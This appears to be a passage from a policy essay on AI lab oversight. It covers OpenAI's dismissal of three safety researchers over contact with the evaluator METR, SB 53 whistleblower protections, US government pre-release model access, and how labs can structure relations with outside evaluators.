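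OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and that it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the break-in. The company has not published the specific violations.

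The three gave their side on 8 October in a four-page letter and in separate posts. Korbak wrote that the head of safety had told him the company no longer trusted him. He wrote that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and that it was given only in conversation. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

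Wang said the company's stated reason in her case was that she had opened an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access to it for recruiting, and its IT staff hadn't acted on her request to remove the access. All three denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of Astra to The Information, which had published an article about them on 1 September.

The two sides' statements are partly compatible. A person can be authorized to speak to an evaluator and still share something she shouldn't, and a company can enforce a real rule more eagerly against someone who has become inconvenient. OpenAI may have good reasons for keeping the details private, including the employees' own privacy. But without them, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was responding to ordinary breaches or punishing the employees for helping METR too much.

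Whichever account is true, other staff will probably share less. A tester who has read both accounts knows that METR's main contact lost his job and that he says the reason concerned METR, but nobody has told her which message was unacceptable. The letter includes a related prediction that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or narrowing its access.

### Whom whistleblower law protects

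SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so it would cover most of the eight. A lab may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report such concerns internally and keep them informed of what happens. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the lab has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

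That protection is strong, but it covers only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager with authority over the employee, or colleagues with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't cover reports to an independent evaluator. Korbak had less legal protection when he talked to METR than he would have had reporting a danger to the attorney general, even though OpenAI had invited METR in and assigned him to talk to it.

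The law also leaves out much of what testers argue about. Suppose one of the eight thinks the lab's biology tests are two years out of date. She may be right, and it may be the company's most important safety problem, but she can't point to a specific danger or a broken promise. She would need either a manager who wanted to hear it or permission to discuss it with an evaluator.

A product manager who notices that the lab has skipped a sign-off isn't covered by the special whistleblower protection, because managing such risks isn't her job. But California's general law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government or a superior. Writing the sign-off into the framework would therefore help her too, because skipping it would then be a breach she could report.

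### Government access before release

Since 2024, the US government has had agreements with some labs to test models before release. In June 2026, a presidential order called for a wider voluntary arrangement that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days early. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare article from October 2026, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, although the order states that it does not create one.

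On 12 June, the Commerce Department used its export powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The department didn't need SB 53 or a similar law to force a product off the market, something METR could never do.

The 30-day wait may help the eight more than the testing does. If the lab has to wait a month for the government, a month-long safety review can run during that time without delaying the release, and a product manager can't blame the safety team for the date. The six-week review from the earlier example would add only two weeks. But the order sets 30 days as a maximum, with no minimum, and an administration that wants American models released quickly could shorten the wait.

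The arrangement also leaves the eight unsure what to expect. The Information reported that by early November the administration was refusing to release information about the arrangement. Safety staff can't design their tests to match the government's if they don't know what it tests or what result would make it object. Its concerns may also differ from theirs. An agency may care a lot about foreign access to a hacking tool and very little about whether the model deceives its developers.

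### When an outside contact helps

Korbak was what Burt would call a go-between. He connected two organizations that otherwise had little direct technical contact. This made him useful to both, but also easy to blame, since any information that reached METR might have come from him. The nurse who introduced nurse-led discharge had a similar position in her hospital, but everyone she spoke to worked for the same employer.

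The risk seems greatest after something has gone wrong. When an evaluator is reviewing a future release, the lab and its tester have roughly the same goal of finding problems early. But if the evaluator is investigating a break-in at another company, a frank answer from the tester could help someone sue the lab. The tester may not notice that her job has changed, particularly if her instructions are still to cooperate fully.

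Outside evaluators' contact with a lab is safer when it is with the lab itself rather than with one employee. At Anthropic, METR's six evaluators have their own access, so they can look up a good deal without asking anyone in particular. If they have to rely on one friendly researcher, she takes a personal risk each time she answers a question, and the contact ends when she leaves.

The eight could therefore ask for a written agreement before an evaluator arrives. The agreement should list what staff may share without asking and name a person who decides doubtful cases within a day or two. At least two people from different departments should attend the important meetings, so that no single employee has to defend her memory of what she said. The lab's lawyers will want the agreement too, because it protects confidential information as well as staff.

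The contract could also extend METR's right to disclose redactions by letting the evaluator say publicly that the lab had removed its main contact or reduced its access, without giving the reason. The lab could still dismiss a tester who broke the rules, but it would have to expect questions about the timing. The evaluator could ask for a replacement with the same access before resuming its work.
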